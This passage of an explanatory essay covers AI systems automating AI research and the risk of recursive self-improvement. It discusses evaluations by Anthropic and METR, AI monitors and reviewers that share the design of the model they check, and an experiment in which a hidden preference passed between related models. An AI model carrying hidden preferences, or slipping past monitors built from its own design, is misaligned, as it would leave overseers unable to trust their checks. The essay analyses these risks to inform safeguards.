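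Anthropic's test of research judgement has a similar limit. The company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done. Its best model in April suggested something better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. So Claude may be good at correcting a project that has gone wrong without being good enough to run one.

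In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked them to carry out each entire research project. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and Anthropic has trained stronger models since.

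Many researchers don't find this very reassuring. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did foundational work on neural networks, joined Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others in a paper warning that the pace of AI development could become uncontrollable. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that last months. Pachocki and Clark's concern deserves weight because they can see unreleased models, but the extrapolations will hold only if the trend behind them continues.

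Recent forecasts have also been too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) Mowshowitz says that, by naive extrapolation, AI will be improving itself without people in less than a year. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the work and has little confidence in that conclusion.

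One flaw, one careless review and one new model would be enough for the route in the table, even without a runaway process. The pace matters because it determines how long people have to look for the flaw before the next model replaces the one they are studying.

### What stays outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about external limits is also their answer to fears about self-improvement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that the field was nowhere close to such self-improvement and that they did not expect it to lead to superintelligence.

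The argument is strong wherever progress depends on the physical world. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars went through a similar cycle of testing and improvement, but it took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill somebody. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build. Anthropic largely agrees, and says that greater intelligence cannot help researchers find out sooner what a drug does over decades of use.

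AI research is closer to chess than to driving, at least when a program can score the result, because a failed attempt uses some computing time but injures nobody. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model has to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Computing power is still an external limit, but Anthropic roughly doubled its pace, and METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

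Slow adoption also protects people less here, because customers who already rely on the old model may switch to its successor by changing a single setting, and their agents keep the same passwords and permissions. If the new model had a flaw, many copies could fail at the same time.

Most of the checks in the table also take place inside the laboratory. A reviewer or monitor is separate from the agent it checks, but if it is a version of the same model, it changes whenever the developer changes that model. The change may improve the check, because a better model catches more bugs, but the check is no longer independent of the AI's design.

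OpenAI's experience suggests that restricting one model can also shift work to others. In August it required its most capable model, Astra, to run in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but researchers offset about 85 per cent of that drop by redirecting computing power to other models. Research as a whole hardly slowed, though the restriction may well have made Astra safer.

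Outsiders have begun to check this work, with mixed success. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason for the redactions, but they leave the public relying on the few people who have seen the evidence.

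The authority argument does not clearly cover this case. People don't usually count a developer's training code as critical infrastructure, and the developers did not leave out safeguards when they let AI work on it. Yet that code shapes a model that banks, hospitals and power companies may use. Someone could defend step 2 by calling the training code a vital system, but that would mean people have already begun to give AI control of a vital system, mostly through thousands of small decisions to save time.

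Researchers cannot read everything that 30,000 agents produce, but they could still review the small part of the code that scores answers, selects training data and runs the monitors, and have another developer's model check it as well. In the owl experiment, the hidden preference generally did not pass between models with different origins, so another developer's model might catch problems that a closely related model would miss.
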